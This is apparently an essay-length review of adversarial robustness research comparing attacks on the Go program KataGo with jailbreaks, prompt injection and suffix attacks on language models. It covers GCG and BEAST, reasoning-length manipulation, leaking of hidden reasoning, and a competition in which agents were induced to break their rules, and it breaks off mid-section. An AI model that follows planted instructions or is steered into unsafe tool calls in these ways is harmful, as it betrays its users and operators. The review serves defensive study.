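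The gift attack, like the last two in the table, faded quickly as the victim searched more. The choice of victim doesn't seem to explain why some attacks fade and others last, because the network hardened over nine rounds appears in both groups. The amount of search the adversaries faced in training doesn't seem to explain it either, since nearly all the later ones trained against at most 512 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that the adversary's starting point matters. The gift and atari adversaries began from an early network that had only learned to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, and they may have settled on fragile tricks. But the adversary that opens by passing began from the finished cyclic adversary, and its attack also faded.

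The same paper defines a Go program's inference-compute robustness against a given opponent as the rate at which the program's win rate rises as it uses more computation per move. The slowest such rate across a set of opponents gives a single measure for the program. The idea is that a robust system should be able to correct its own mistakes if it has time to check its work.

As a baseline for these rates, the team played each victim against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. A victim that needs more search to beat an adversary than its own copy does not have inference-compute robustness. By this standard, none of the defended networks was strongly robust against the strongest adversaries, though they did fairly well against the gift and atari attacks. The test is demanding because the copy is a superhuman player and the adversaries lose to amateurs.

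The adversary's falling win rate may also overstate how much extra search protects KataGo. The adversary normally predicts the victim's replies from the victim's network alone. The more the victim searches, the more often those predictions are wrong, so the adversary can lose even if KataGo has become no better at defending against the attack. Wang and colleagues found that in five of the nine games out of 50 that the adversary lost to a victim with a million visits, it had trapped the ring and then let it escape. When they had the adversary simulate some of the victim's search as well, it found the winning move in all five positions, and in three of them it needed to simulate no more than 100 visits. If it had gone on to win those five games, the victim would have won only four of the 50, even with a million visits.

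The adversary searched 600 visits per move, using the victim's network for about half of them and its own much smaller network for the rest. That comes to around 10¹³ operations per move, about one thirty-thousandth of what the victim used at 10 million visits. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help it.

### Why search inherits the network's mistake

KataGo's search averages the network's estimates, so it misjudges a ring until it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, often only a move or two before the capture. Until then, the move that would save the ring scores no better than dozens of others, and the search hardly examines it if the policy gives it a low probability. Even after some lines reach the capture, the earlier mistaken estimates outnumber the correct ones, and the search needs many more visits there before the average falls.

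The number of visits needed to see a trap grows quickly with the trap's length. If the search explores five moves at each turn, looking two moves further ahead takes about 25 times as many visits. An adversary can exploit this by setting traps that close later. A Go expert on the team studied 25 games the victim lost with a low level of search and 25 it lost with 10 million visits, and identified the victim's last chance to win in each. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after that point in the first group and 8.4 in the second. The positions in the second group also looked more complicated.

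To separate KataGo's judgement from the adversary's forecasting errors, the expert chose ten positions from games KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each giving it one last chance to win. The researchers then increased KataGo's search and recorded whether it ranked a winning move first. It did so in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. Extra search therefore improves KataGo's judgement of rings and gives some protection to an operator who has enough compute for it.

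These positions came from an older adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The researchers also took five positions from games that the finished adversary won against a victim with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits in each. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. By the conversion above, a billion visits take as much computation as about 17 million tokens from a model with a trillion active parameters.

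This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that KataGo blunders because it does too little computation. However, a larger network might have evaluated the positions correctly, in which case a few hundred visits might have been enough.

### Language models that reason before they answer

Since late 2024, many language models have written out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers can adjust its length. This is the nearest thing a language model has to KataGo's search. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protected two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from adversarial attacks. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

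Many of the tests used arithmetic, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. The model received a problem and a passage it was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second language model that revised its attack based on earlier failures, up to 25 times. A third directly adjusted the numbers that represent words inside the model, which an outsider could not do.

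When the attacker used examples, adding more of them made the attack succeed more often, but for any fixed number of examples the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate sometimes rose at first, because with very little reasoning the model couldn't always multiply its answer by seven, as the attacker wanted. In another test, the attacker inserted instructions into a web page where the model looked up facts, and longer reasoning brought the success rate to zero in most settings.

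Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels. Each success took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried each level's successful prompts on the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, but the attackers still reached 20 successes at every level.

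Zaremba and colleagues report several cases in which extra reasoning helped little or not at all:

- When the attacking model could rephrase requests for harmful information however it liked, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Many of the rephrased requests were arguably harmless, and the researchers blame unclear rules about what counts as a violation, not a lack of robustness.
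- On photographs that attackers had altered to fool a different model, accuracy improved with more reasoning but many attacks still worked.
- When the attacker could adjust enough of the model's internal numbers without restriction, the attack succeeded nearly every time.

Attackers can also target reasoning time itself. A prompt that persuaded the model to think less made o1-mini much easier to attack, though it worked less well on o1-preview. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of typical length, and the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops in those long cases. KataGo's operator, by contrast, sets the number of visits, and the opponent's moves can't change it.

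Zaremba and colleagues contrast these gains with those from making models larger, which they say has improved robustness little, if at all, without adversarial training. If they are right, extra computation per decision can make language models more robust in a way that extra size has not. But their results mostly show that attacks take more effort. An attacker with more examples or more attempts could usually regain some of the lost success rate.

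### Where later experiments limit the result

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the budget, they made it answer at once, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

With the full budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions that attackers had hidden in its input, up from about 35% with the smallest budget. Its success at keeping a secret phrase rose from about 60% to 80%. So models below frontier size can benefit from reasoning, although longer reasoning made little difference to any of the models on plainly harmful requests. However, the attacks were fixed in advance and fairly simple, and Go networks also do well against attacks that aren't adapted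 to them.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers looked at the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. If each token of reasoning has at least a chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so somewhere is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in ten thousand (a number chosen only for illustration), this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, one 14-billion-parameter model kept the attacker's instructions out of its reasoning less often as the budget grew, falling from about 90% of cases to below 20%. Wu and colleagues point out that this often does no harm, because an attacker who plants instructions usually wants to change the model's final answer. It matters more when the attacker can read the reasoning and it contains a secret. Hiding the reasoning helps but doesn't fully protect it, since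 people in a public competition extracted the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

More reasoning can also make a model less safe when it can act while it reasons. The same researchers told models they could call outside programs while reasoning, then planted instructions to make unsafe calls. One model resisted these instructions every time with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but about 87% of the time with 8,000. The calls were simulated, so this is only a first indication of how real agents would behave.

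Altered images provide the closest parallel to KataGo's rings. OpenAI's vision model misclassified 46% of one set of attacked images, and still misclassified 39% with the most reasoning shown. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computation helps only if training has already made the model able to understand attacked inputs. They compared vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. In one experiment, the attacker adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. As a crude way of adding computation, the researchers repeated a correct description of the image in the prompt up to five times and told the model to trust it over the picture. This raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no adversarial training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the model with the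 most.

Larger size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. Reasoning raised the accuracy of a model with 72 billion parameters from 57% to 67.5% on ordinary images, but only from 13% to 18% on attacked ones. A model with 90 billion parameters improved from 27% to 27.5% on attacked images. A much smaller model with adversarial training gained 11 points on both attacked and ordinary images. The smaller model took an easier multiple-choice test, so only the gains can be compared, and only roughly. If a model initially misreads an image, its reasoning builds on the error, much as KataGo's search builds on a wrong evaluation.

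The Go results only partly fit this idea. Hardening and search together almost defeated the atari attack, but search helped the hardened network less against its strongest adversary than it helped the unhardened network against the original attack.

### What search can check and reasoning cannot

KataGo's search follows the exact rules of Go, so if it looks far enough ahead, it reaches a position in which the ring has been captured and the stones are off the board, regardless of any error in the network. With unlimited search it would play perfectly. A language model has no comparable safeguard when it reasons in words. The same network writes and evaluates each step, so if it misinterprets the question, a longer chain can repeat the mistake or add to it. Because KataGo has this advantage, its failures at a billion visits are more worrying for language models.

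KataGo's opponent can also influence the search only by placing stones. A language model reasons about the text an attacker gives it, so the attacker can use that text to argue with the model, distract it or tell it to stop early. Some language models can now check their work with outside tools, for example by running a program or a proof checker. This makes them more like KataGo when an exact check exists, but there usually isn't one for a question such as whether an email is a trick.

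Reasoning in words may be more powerful than KataGo's search in another respect. The search can only try moves and see what happens, so it has to discover the danger afresh in every game. A language model can state a general rule and apply it to a case it has never seen. In one o1 transcript, the model noted that the planted examples all answered 42, considered doing the same, and then concluded that it should follow the instruction to ignore the passage. A person who defends a ring by counting its liberties does something similar. But this helps only if the model has the right rule and recognises that it applies, and Zaremba and colleagues say that extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule but doesn't supply one.

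These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Models from late 2026 are far more capable, so the percentages may well have changed, but there is still no exact way to check most reasoning in words.

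## A controlled study of language models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

Nobody has yet attacked a series of Go networks that differ only in size, but Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) have done so for language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, they attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, gave many of them adversarial training, and attacked them again. Two of the researchers, Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, had also worked on the attacks against KataGo.

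The Go networks fall within this size range. The smallest model is about a sixth the size of the 47-million-parameter KataGo network that Wang and colleagues beat, and the largest is about 300 times its size. One model has 44.7 million parameters, almost as many as that KataGo network, though more than half of them are in the table that turns each token into a list of numbers.

### Models, tasks and attacks

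Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of ten models built for research. All ten were trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of public text by the same procedure, so size is nearly the only thing that varies. The other family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, is more capable, but it is harder to isolate the effect of size because its developers have not released the training data and put the models through several further stages of training. Howe and colleagues had enough computing power for the versions from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but not for the largest, at 72 billion.

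The Pythia models span about a 1,500-fold range in parameter count but are trained on the same data. By the law of robustness, this makes Pythia a favorable test of the hypothesis that size helps.

KataGo's training compute also falls within the study's range. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, a quarter of the rough estimate for KataGo's 2022 network. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 9 × 10²³, or 11 times KataGo's estimate.

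In six of the seven tasks, the model chooses between two labels. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label, then trained each model further on 20,000 examples of the task. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models before any attack, in the worst of several training runs.

| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
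|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Whether a review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Helpfulness | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmlessness | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Password match | Whether two passwords are identical | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Word length | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

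The seventh task tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. For this task, Howe and colleagues used the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which already had safety training, and GPT-4o judged whether the attacked model had answered the request.

All three attacks are automated and add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, after the original text, which stays unchanged. The simplest tries random strings until one works. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's parameters to improve the string step by step. The third, BEAST, builds its string without access to the parameters. Running the random attack or GCG for longer makes it stronger, and the researchers used this to vary the attacker's effort.

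The attack success rate counts only the cases that a model got right before the attack, because a model that fails on an attacked input might have been unable to do the task anyway. In its worst run, the smallest Pythia model misjudged 14% of film reviews without an attack, while the largest misjudged 4.5%. The gap is much wider on the refusal task, where the smallest Qwen model failed on 44% of requests before any attack and the largest on 2%. Counting these failures as successful attacks would make small models look more vulnerable than they are.

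This rule does not remove every effect of ability. On the helpfulness task, the smallest and largest Pythia models are both right about 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If a model knows the answer in some cases and guesses in the rest, nearly two thirds of its correct answers are lucky guesses, which an attacker should be able to overturn easily. A high attack success rate on this task is therefore less informative than a high rate on the spam task would be.

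### Size without safety training

The film review results are the study's strongest support for the size objection. Ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly 100% of the reviews it had judged correctly, but fooled the largest on fewer than 20%. The largest model had 1,500 times as many parameters and had not been trained to resist attacks.

On spam, by contrast, the attack success rate went up between 123.7 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a more than 50-fold increase in model size. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference.

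The word-length result is evidence against explaining fragility by a lack of capacity. Comparing the lengths of two words is about as easy as a language task can be, and a model with 7.6 million parameters already does it fairly well, so the largest model, with 11.6 billion, has far more capacity than it needs. If fragility came mainly from having too few parameters for the task, that model should have been hard to fool, and it wasn't. This also casts doubt on a lack of capacity as the explanation for KataGo's fragility, since training evidently doesn't always use spare parameters to make a network robust.

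In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness. Size made less difference than in Pythia, partly because the Qwen models cover a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data also contributed, because it was very extensive and included much text written by larger models. A small model trained on a larger model's text may have picked up some of that model's robustness, in which case comparing sizes within the family would understate the effect of size.

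On the refusal task, larger Qwen models did better both before and after the attack. But only the versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters behaved correctly more than 90% of the time before the attack, and three models are weak evidence for a trend. The study relies on classification mainly because even tiny models are competent at it, which let the researchers compare sizes across three orders of magnitude.

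The results also vary a lot between training runs of the same size, and a model is often easier to fool than a slightly smaller one. Researchers comparing only two or three sizes could have found that larger size helped, hurt or made no difference, depending on which sizes they picked.

Howe and colleagues used ten steps of GCG on film reviews, spam and passwords, but only two on the other three classification tasks, to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%. Rates for different tasks are therefore not comparable. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) explained in an earlier version of the study, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, that with more steps the success rate rose to nearly 100%. The fall from nearly 100% to under 20% on film reviews was measured with attacks that stopped after ten steps, and attackers who used more steps could still fool large models that had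 no defence.

### What a larger model costs to attack

A larger model takes more compute to attack even if it is no more robust. Each step of GCG runs the attacked model many times, and the compute for each run is proportional to the number of parameters. Ten steps against the largest Pythia model therefore take about 1,500 times as much compute as ten steps against the smallest.

The developer's compute rises in the same way. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. For a Pythia model with N parameters, it takes about

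6 · N · 300 billion = 1.8 × 10¹² · N operations

Dividing the attacker's compute by this figure cancels N, so a given number of attack steps takes the same fraction of pretraining compute at every model size. Any remaining difference between sizes comes from how many steps an attack needs to succeed. Attackers generally needed a larger fraction to reach the same success rate against larger models on film reviews, spam and the two conversation tasks, but not on word length.

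The right measure depends on the attacker. A hobbyist with one graphics card has a fixed budget, so what that person can break depends on the absolute figure. If both sides' budgets grow together, the fraction is the better guide.

The fraction can mislead, as can the relative attack compute measured for KataGo, because it falls whenever the developer trains the model for longer, even if the model is no easier to attack. Howe and colleagues estimate that most Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as Pythia. The same number of attack steps therefore gives a fraction 35 times smaller for one of these Qwen models than for a Pythia model of equal size.

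As attackers used more compute, their success rate rose very regularly. If ρ is the success rate and κ the attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute, the results lie close to a line

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

The quantity ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so a success rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and a rate of 90% to odds of 9. Doubling the attacker's compute multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. A small success rate is nearly equal to the odds, so it grows roughly in proportion to κᵃ.

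A model can therefore be harder to attack because the whole line is lower, or because its slope a is smaller, so extra compute helps the attacker less. In a talk about the study, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave said that larger models tend to have both advantages.

The slopes support this less firmly than that summary suggests. Howe and colleagues measured *a* for each model, then fitted a straight line to show how *a* changes with model size. In the table, a negative slope means extra compute gains the attacker less against larger models. R² is the share of the variation in *a* between models that the line explains.

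| Family | Attack | Task | Change in a for each tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | GCG | Film reviews | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Pythia | GCG | Helpfulness | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Pythia | GCG | Harmlessness | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | GCG | Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pythia | GCG | Password match | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pythia | GCG | Word length | +0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pythia | BEAST | Harmlessness | −0.09 | 0.06 |
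| Pythia | BEAST | Spam | +0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 | GCG | Spam | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 | GCG | Harmlessness | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | BEAST | Harmlessness | −0.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 | BEAST | Spam | +0.25 | 0.32 |

Eight of the twelve numbers are negative, but only the fits for film reviews and helpfulness explain more than half the variation. On spam, extra compute helped BEAST more against larger models in both families. The Qwen fits also use only four or five model sizes. Howe and colleagues warn that the fits can mislead, because the attack curves for the +0.11 result suggest that larger models do better.

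For film reviews, a falling slope can greatly increase the compute an attacker needs. Suppose the slope a is 2 for the smallest Pythia model (a value chosen only for illustration). The fitted change of −0.42 for each tenfold increase in model size then lowers it to 1.58 for a model ten times as large and to about 0.66 for the largest. To raise the success rate from 10% to 50%, an attacker has to multiply the odds of success by nine, which takes 3 times as much compute against the smallest model, 4 times as much against the model ten times its size, and about 28 times as much against the largest.

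This is a real benefit of size, but all three attackers in the example reach 50%, and each could reach 90% with more compute. In the formula, the success rate approaches 100% as the attacker's compute grows, as long as a is above zero. On the tasks where size helped, it moved the undefended models' curves towards higher compute and made them less steep, but it did not make them level off, which the size objection requires.

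### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples and added the results to a growing pool. They trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data, favouring recent attacks and those the model still got badly wrong. Over the rounds, they strengthened the attacks from 8 steps to 64.

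Adversarial training worked much better than making the models larger. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. In the 2024 version of the study, going from the smallest to the largest models reduced the success rate on film reviews from 99% to 15%, whereas adversarial training that used less than 2% of a model's pretraining compute reduced it from 95% to 2%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same or improved, unlike in Go, where hardening KataGo made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. This contrast may be little evidence about the effect of size, because the ability to sort emails is much easier to preserve than superhuman skill at Go.

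Larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning that they needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. Before adversarial training, a 12-step attack in the 2024 experiments on spam fooled all but one of the models more than half the time. After five rounds, or 5,000 training examples, it fooled every model less than 10% of the time, and the three largest 1% of the time or less.

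Larger models need fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but they need more compute. A training example takes about 870 times as much compute for the 6.7-billion-parameter model as for the smallest. The researchers trained the larger model for five rounds and the smallest for sixty, and the five rounds still took more than 70 times as much compute.

The better model size for hardening depends on whether compute or examples of attacks are scarcer. Developers who can generate attacks automatically, as KataGo's can, are limited mainly by compute, and a small model takes less compute to harden. If human experts find only a few attacks a week, examples are scarce and a larger model has the advantage.

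Rings rarely come up in KataGo's self-play, so the size objection also depends here on larger networks learning more from the same number of examples. Three KataGo networks showed no such advantage, but their sizes differed only about fourfold. The Pythia models differ in size by a factor of almost 900, and over that range the larger models do learn more from the same number of examples.

Some of the larger models' advantage after adversarial training may come from starting out more robust, however. When Howe and colleagues plotted robustness against the fraction of pretraining compute used for adversarial training, models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so the larger models kept their initial lead but did not extend it. The attacks also grew stronger over the course of each model's own training run. By the fifth round, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was training against attacks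 of 64 steps and the smallest model against attacks of about 13. A large model may therefore look better after five rounds because it trained against stronger attacks.

### Attacks the models had not trained on

Developers can't know in advance which attacks their models will face, and KataGo's defences failed when the adversary changed its approach. Howe and colleagues therefore tested the hardened models on several attacks that were not used in training.

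Models of every size that were trained against GCG held up when the attack ran for twice as many steps. The training also protected them well against BEAST, a weaker attack, regardless of size. When the researchers trained models on random strings instead, small models benefited more. GCG's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models were relying on such crude methods that merely seeing some odd strings helped. This training still gave poor protection overall, since most models failed more than half the time.

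Model size did matter when the researchers moved the attack string, which had always come after the text in training. When they put it 90% of the way through the text instead, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. This is the study's best evidence that a larger model learns something more general from the same attacks. Small models may have learned to resist gibberish only at the very end of a text, and larger models to resist it near the end as well.

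How large a model must be to cope with the moved string depends on the task. At 0.5 billion parameters, models in both families could cope with it on spam, but the Qwen model could not on harmlessness, which is much harder. This fits the argument that a network's size means little unless it is compared with the difficulty of its task.

When the researchers put the gibberish string at the start of the text, the largest models failed like the smallest, and no size reliably applied what it had learned. The test is slow to run, so each result comes from only one training run. Still, even the largest models had not learned that the gibberish was irrelevant, since a person who understood this would ignore it wherever it appeared.

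Howe and colleagues interpret the two results together as a trend in which larger models can cope with attacks that differ somewhat more from those in their training. That would be encouraging, since a still larger model might then cope with the string at the start. But the trend rests on very few data points, and an attacker can still win with an attack that differs too much from the training for the model to handle.

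### The offence-defence balance

The attacker and the defender can both use more compute, so the study also measured who gains when they do. For each model, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute the developer used on adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needed, per input, to succeed 2% of the time. They used logarithmic scales, on which a straight line with slope s means that

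attack compute needed ∝ (adversarial training compute)^s

When the slope s is 1 and the developer doubles the compute for adversarial training, the attacker also has to double its compute to keep the same success rate. When s is below 1, the attacker needs less than double, so its success rate rises if both sides double. The slope was below 1 for every model in the study.

If the slope is 0.7, for example, a developer who uses ten times as much compute on adversarial training makes the attacker use about five times as much for the same success rate. A thousandfold increase in the developer's compute raises the attacker's requirement only about 126-fold. An attacker who started with just enough compute for a 2% success rate, and who also increases it a thousandfold, then has about eight times what that success rate requires. The developer's extra compute makes attacks much less successful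 if the attacker's compute stays the same, but the developer loses ground if the attacker's compute grows at the same rate.

The slope describes how the compute needed for attack and defense grows, not the size of the gap between them. The 2024 version reported that attacking one input took orders of magnitude less compute than the adversarial training meant to prevent it. A developer could therefore remain far behind attackers for a long time even with a slope above 1.

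When the researchers measured the compute used for attack and defence as fractions of pretraining compute, the lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so an attacker needed a larger fraction for the same fraction spent on defence. The attacker's advantage therefore shrinks as models grow, even though the slope for each individual model favours the attacker.

Howe and colleagues conclude from this that if the trend continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training will eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. Their 2024 version was less hopeful for the defender. It used a target success rate of 5%, and the largest model to receive adversarial training had 2.6 billion parameters. They found the two sides roughly level in some settings and the attacker ahead in others, and concluded that adversarial training alone would not be enough even for larger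 models. The 2025 version extended this training to models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and added the Qwen family, but its more hopeful conclusion is an extrapolation to models larger than any it includes.

### What the defender's advantage depends on

"Eventually" could mean after a very large increase in size. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking one input takes a thousandth of the compute used for adversarial training, and that each tenfold increase in model size closes the gap by a factor of three. Closing it completely would take a little over six tenfold increases, or a model about two million times as large. Starting from 6.7 billion parameters, that model would be over a thousand times the size of the largest models of 2026, which may have ten trillion parameters. If each tenfold increase instead closed the gap by a factor of ten, a model with about 7 trillion parameters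 would be enough. The forecast is therefore compatible with defenders already having the advantage at the frontier, and also with that advantage never being practical. Which is right depends on how fast the lines move, which is hard to estimate because the results for different tasks are noisy.

The forecast also assumes that the attacker uses the same attack the developer trained against. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different attack or with the string in a different place, the slopes were worse for the defender. Real attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence, so these slopes are probably closer to what a developer would face.

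Both attack and defence methods will also improve. Howe and colleagues caution that whether a model withstands today's best attacks, at a given level of compute, may be a poor guide to whether it will be safe later. GCG is a slow way to produce training examples for the defender, and methods that alter a model's internal numbers directly, without searching for a string of text, take much less compute. They think the slopes might come to favour the defender with those methods.

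The two amounts of compute are also hard to compare because adversarial training happens once and protects the model on every input, while the plot shows the compute needed to attack a single input. An attacker who wants to get a million spam emails past a filter, and has to search for a new string each time, needs a million times as much. By that measure the defender is better placed than the plot suggests. But an attack found once may work many times, as the cyclic attack did. Howe and colleagues searched separately for each input, so their study doesn't show how often an attacker could reuse a string. If some strings work on many inputs and take little compute to find, the compute per input falls towards zero.

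The target of 2% is also less strict than it sounds. An attacker who has to fool the model on one particular input will usually fail at that level. But an attacker who can choose among many possible emails needs only one that works, and finding it would take about 50 tries, which is a substantial but finite obstacle.

### Limits of the study

Nearly all the evidence comes from classifiers that choose between two labels. Developers use classifiers to filter spam and to screen what chatbots receive and produce. But a chatbot can fail in far more ways than by choosing the wrong label, and its attackers can do far more than add a string to a fixed text. The refusal task is closer to ordinary chatbot use, and Howe and colleagues say its results resemble those for the classifiers. However, they tested only one model family on this task and did no adversarial training on it.

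They also assume that adding the string never changes the right answer. This is true by construction for the password and word-length tasks. They checked a sample by hand for the other classification tasks.

Howe and colleagues tested only one defence at length, adversarial training. Companies that run frontier models are likely to combine several defences, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs, and a combination might grow in strength differently from any one of them. One candidate is a filter that rejects improbable text, since most of the attack strings look like nonsense. Howe and colleagues tried such a filter on 21 inputs that BEAST had attacked. The attack raised the score of the most improbable passage in only two of them, and the scores of ordinary emails and conversations varied so much that any cut-off would have blocked many harmless texts or let many attacks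 through.

The compute figures are also slightly uncertain. A programming error understated the attack compute for the 11.6-billion-parameter model on spam, and the researchers corrected it by scaling the figure to match the other sizes. The error doesn't affect the success rates.

The study differs most from frontier models in size. A frontier model may use a trillion active parameters, about 70 times as many as the largest model in the study and about 86 times as many as the largest that received adversarial training. This hardly matters for Go, since the study covers every size of Go network that researchers have attacked, as well as much larger sizes. A Go network with 10 billion parameters would fall within the range that Howe and colleagues tested. Their results give its builders some reason to expect attacks to take more compute, though little reason to skip adversarial training.

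## Evidence from models of frontier size

The largest model Howe and colleagues attacked had 14 billion parameters, so anyone who thinks KataGo's network was too small to be robust can say the same of every model they tested. A proper test would require training several models of frontier size that differ only in size, and the companies that could afford this rarely disclose how large their models are. The evidence above 14 billion parameters therefore mostly records how often people succeed in attacking released models, and how much time and money they spend doing it.

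Those models differ in much more than size, and a controlled study of smaller models shows how much the other differences can matter.

### The compute needed for a breach

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute an attacker needs to jailbreak a model, that is, to make it comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most tests report only how many jailbreaks succeed within a fixed number of attempts, although one attempt can take many times as much compute as another. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead recorded the average number of operations an attacker had used per request by the time half of 200 harmful requests had succeeded. The attacker could take at most ten steps on each request.

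They compared three automated attacks. GCG, which Howe and colleagues also used, takes the most compute. The second uses another language model to revise the request after each failure. The third uses ready-made prompts and takes the least compute. The table gives the compute needed against three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations per request.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase | Success within ten steps, smallest and largest |
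|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 174 | 400 | 20 times | 99%, 73% |
| Revision by a second model | 16 | 34 | 39 | 2.5 times | 99%, 97% |
| Ready-made prompts | 8 | 13 | 23 | 2.8 times | 99%, 94% |

All three attacks needed more compute against larger models, but the increase was large only for GCG. The attacks that needed less compute still worked on nearly every request against the largest model, and attackers can choose whichever needs the least. An attacker with ready-made prompts needed only 2.8 times as much compute against a model with 15 times as many parameters.

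The largest model also took about 15 times as much compute to train as the smallest, if both were trained on the same amount of text. Relative to training compute, GCG therefore used only about a third more compute on the largest model than on the smallest, and ready-made prompts used about a fifth as much. Part of the drop for ready-made prompts arises because Ehghaghi and colleagues include in their totals a judge model that checks every answer, which uses the same amount of compute whatever the size of the target.

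They also attacked the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 at four stages of its training, with the number of parameters unchanged. Before any fine-tuning, ready-made prompts needed 9 trillion operations per request to succeed half the time. After the first stage of fine-tuning, on examples of good answers, the prompts needed 52 trillion. Two further stages reduced this to 41 and 26 trillion, and the share of requests that succeeded within ten steps rose from 50% back to 90%. The first stage of fine-tuning increased the compute this attack needed about twice as much as a 15-fold increase in size did in Qwen2.5, though the comparison is rough because the two families differ in other ways.

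Safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. The revising attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the ordinary 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 75% of requests to a version with extra safety training. But GCG's success rate was 36% against the ordinary version and 67% against the one with extra training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the extra training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training.

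An attacker may not have to run the large model while searching. Ehghaghi and colleagues took strings that GCG found against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and the success rate soon stopped rising, so the larger model kept a good deal of protection. But the compute for the search depended on the small model's size, so a larger target would not have increased it.

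None of the models in these experiments has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are not direct evidence about frontier models. They do show that training, as well as size, can make models harder to attack, which matters for every comparison of commercial systems below.

### A public competition against 22 frontier models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition to attack AI agents, which are language models that can take actions with software tools. The security company Gray Swan AI held the competition in March and April 2025, and the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 frontier models in 44 simulated settings, each with rules that the agent was supposed to follow, such as keeping another patient's medical records private.

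The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 30. They got every model to break its rules in every way the organisers had asked them to try. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they wrote to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they planted their instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page.

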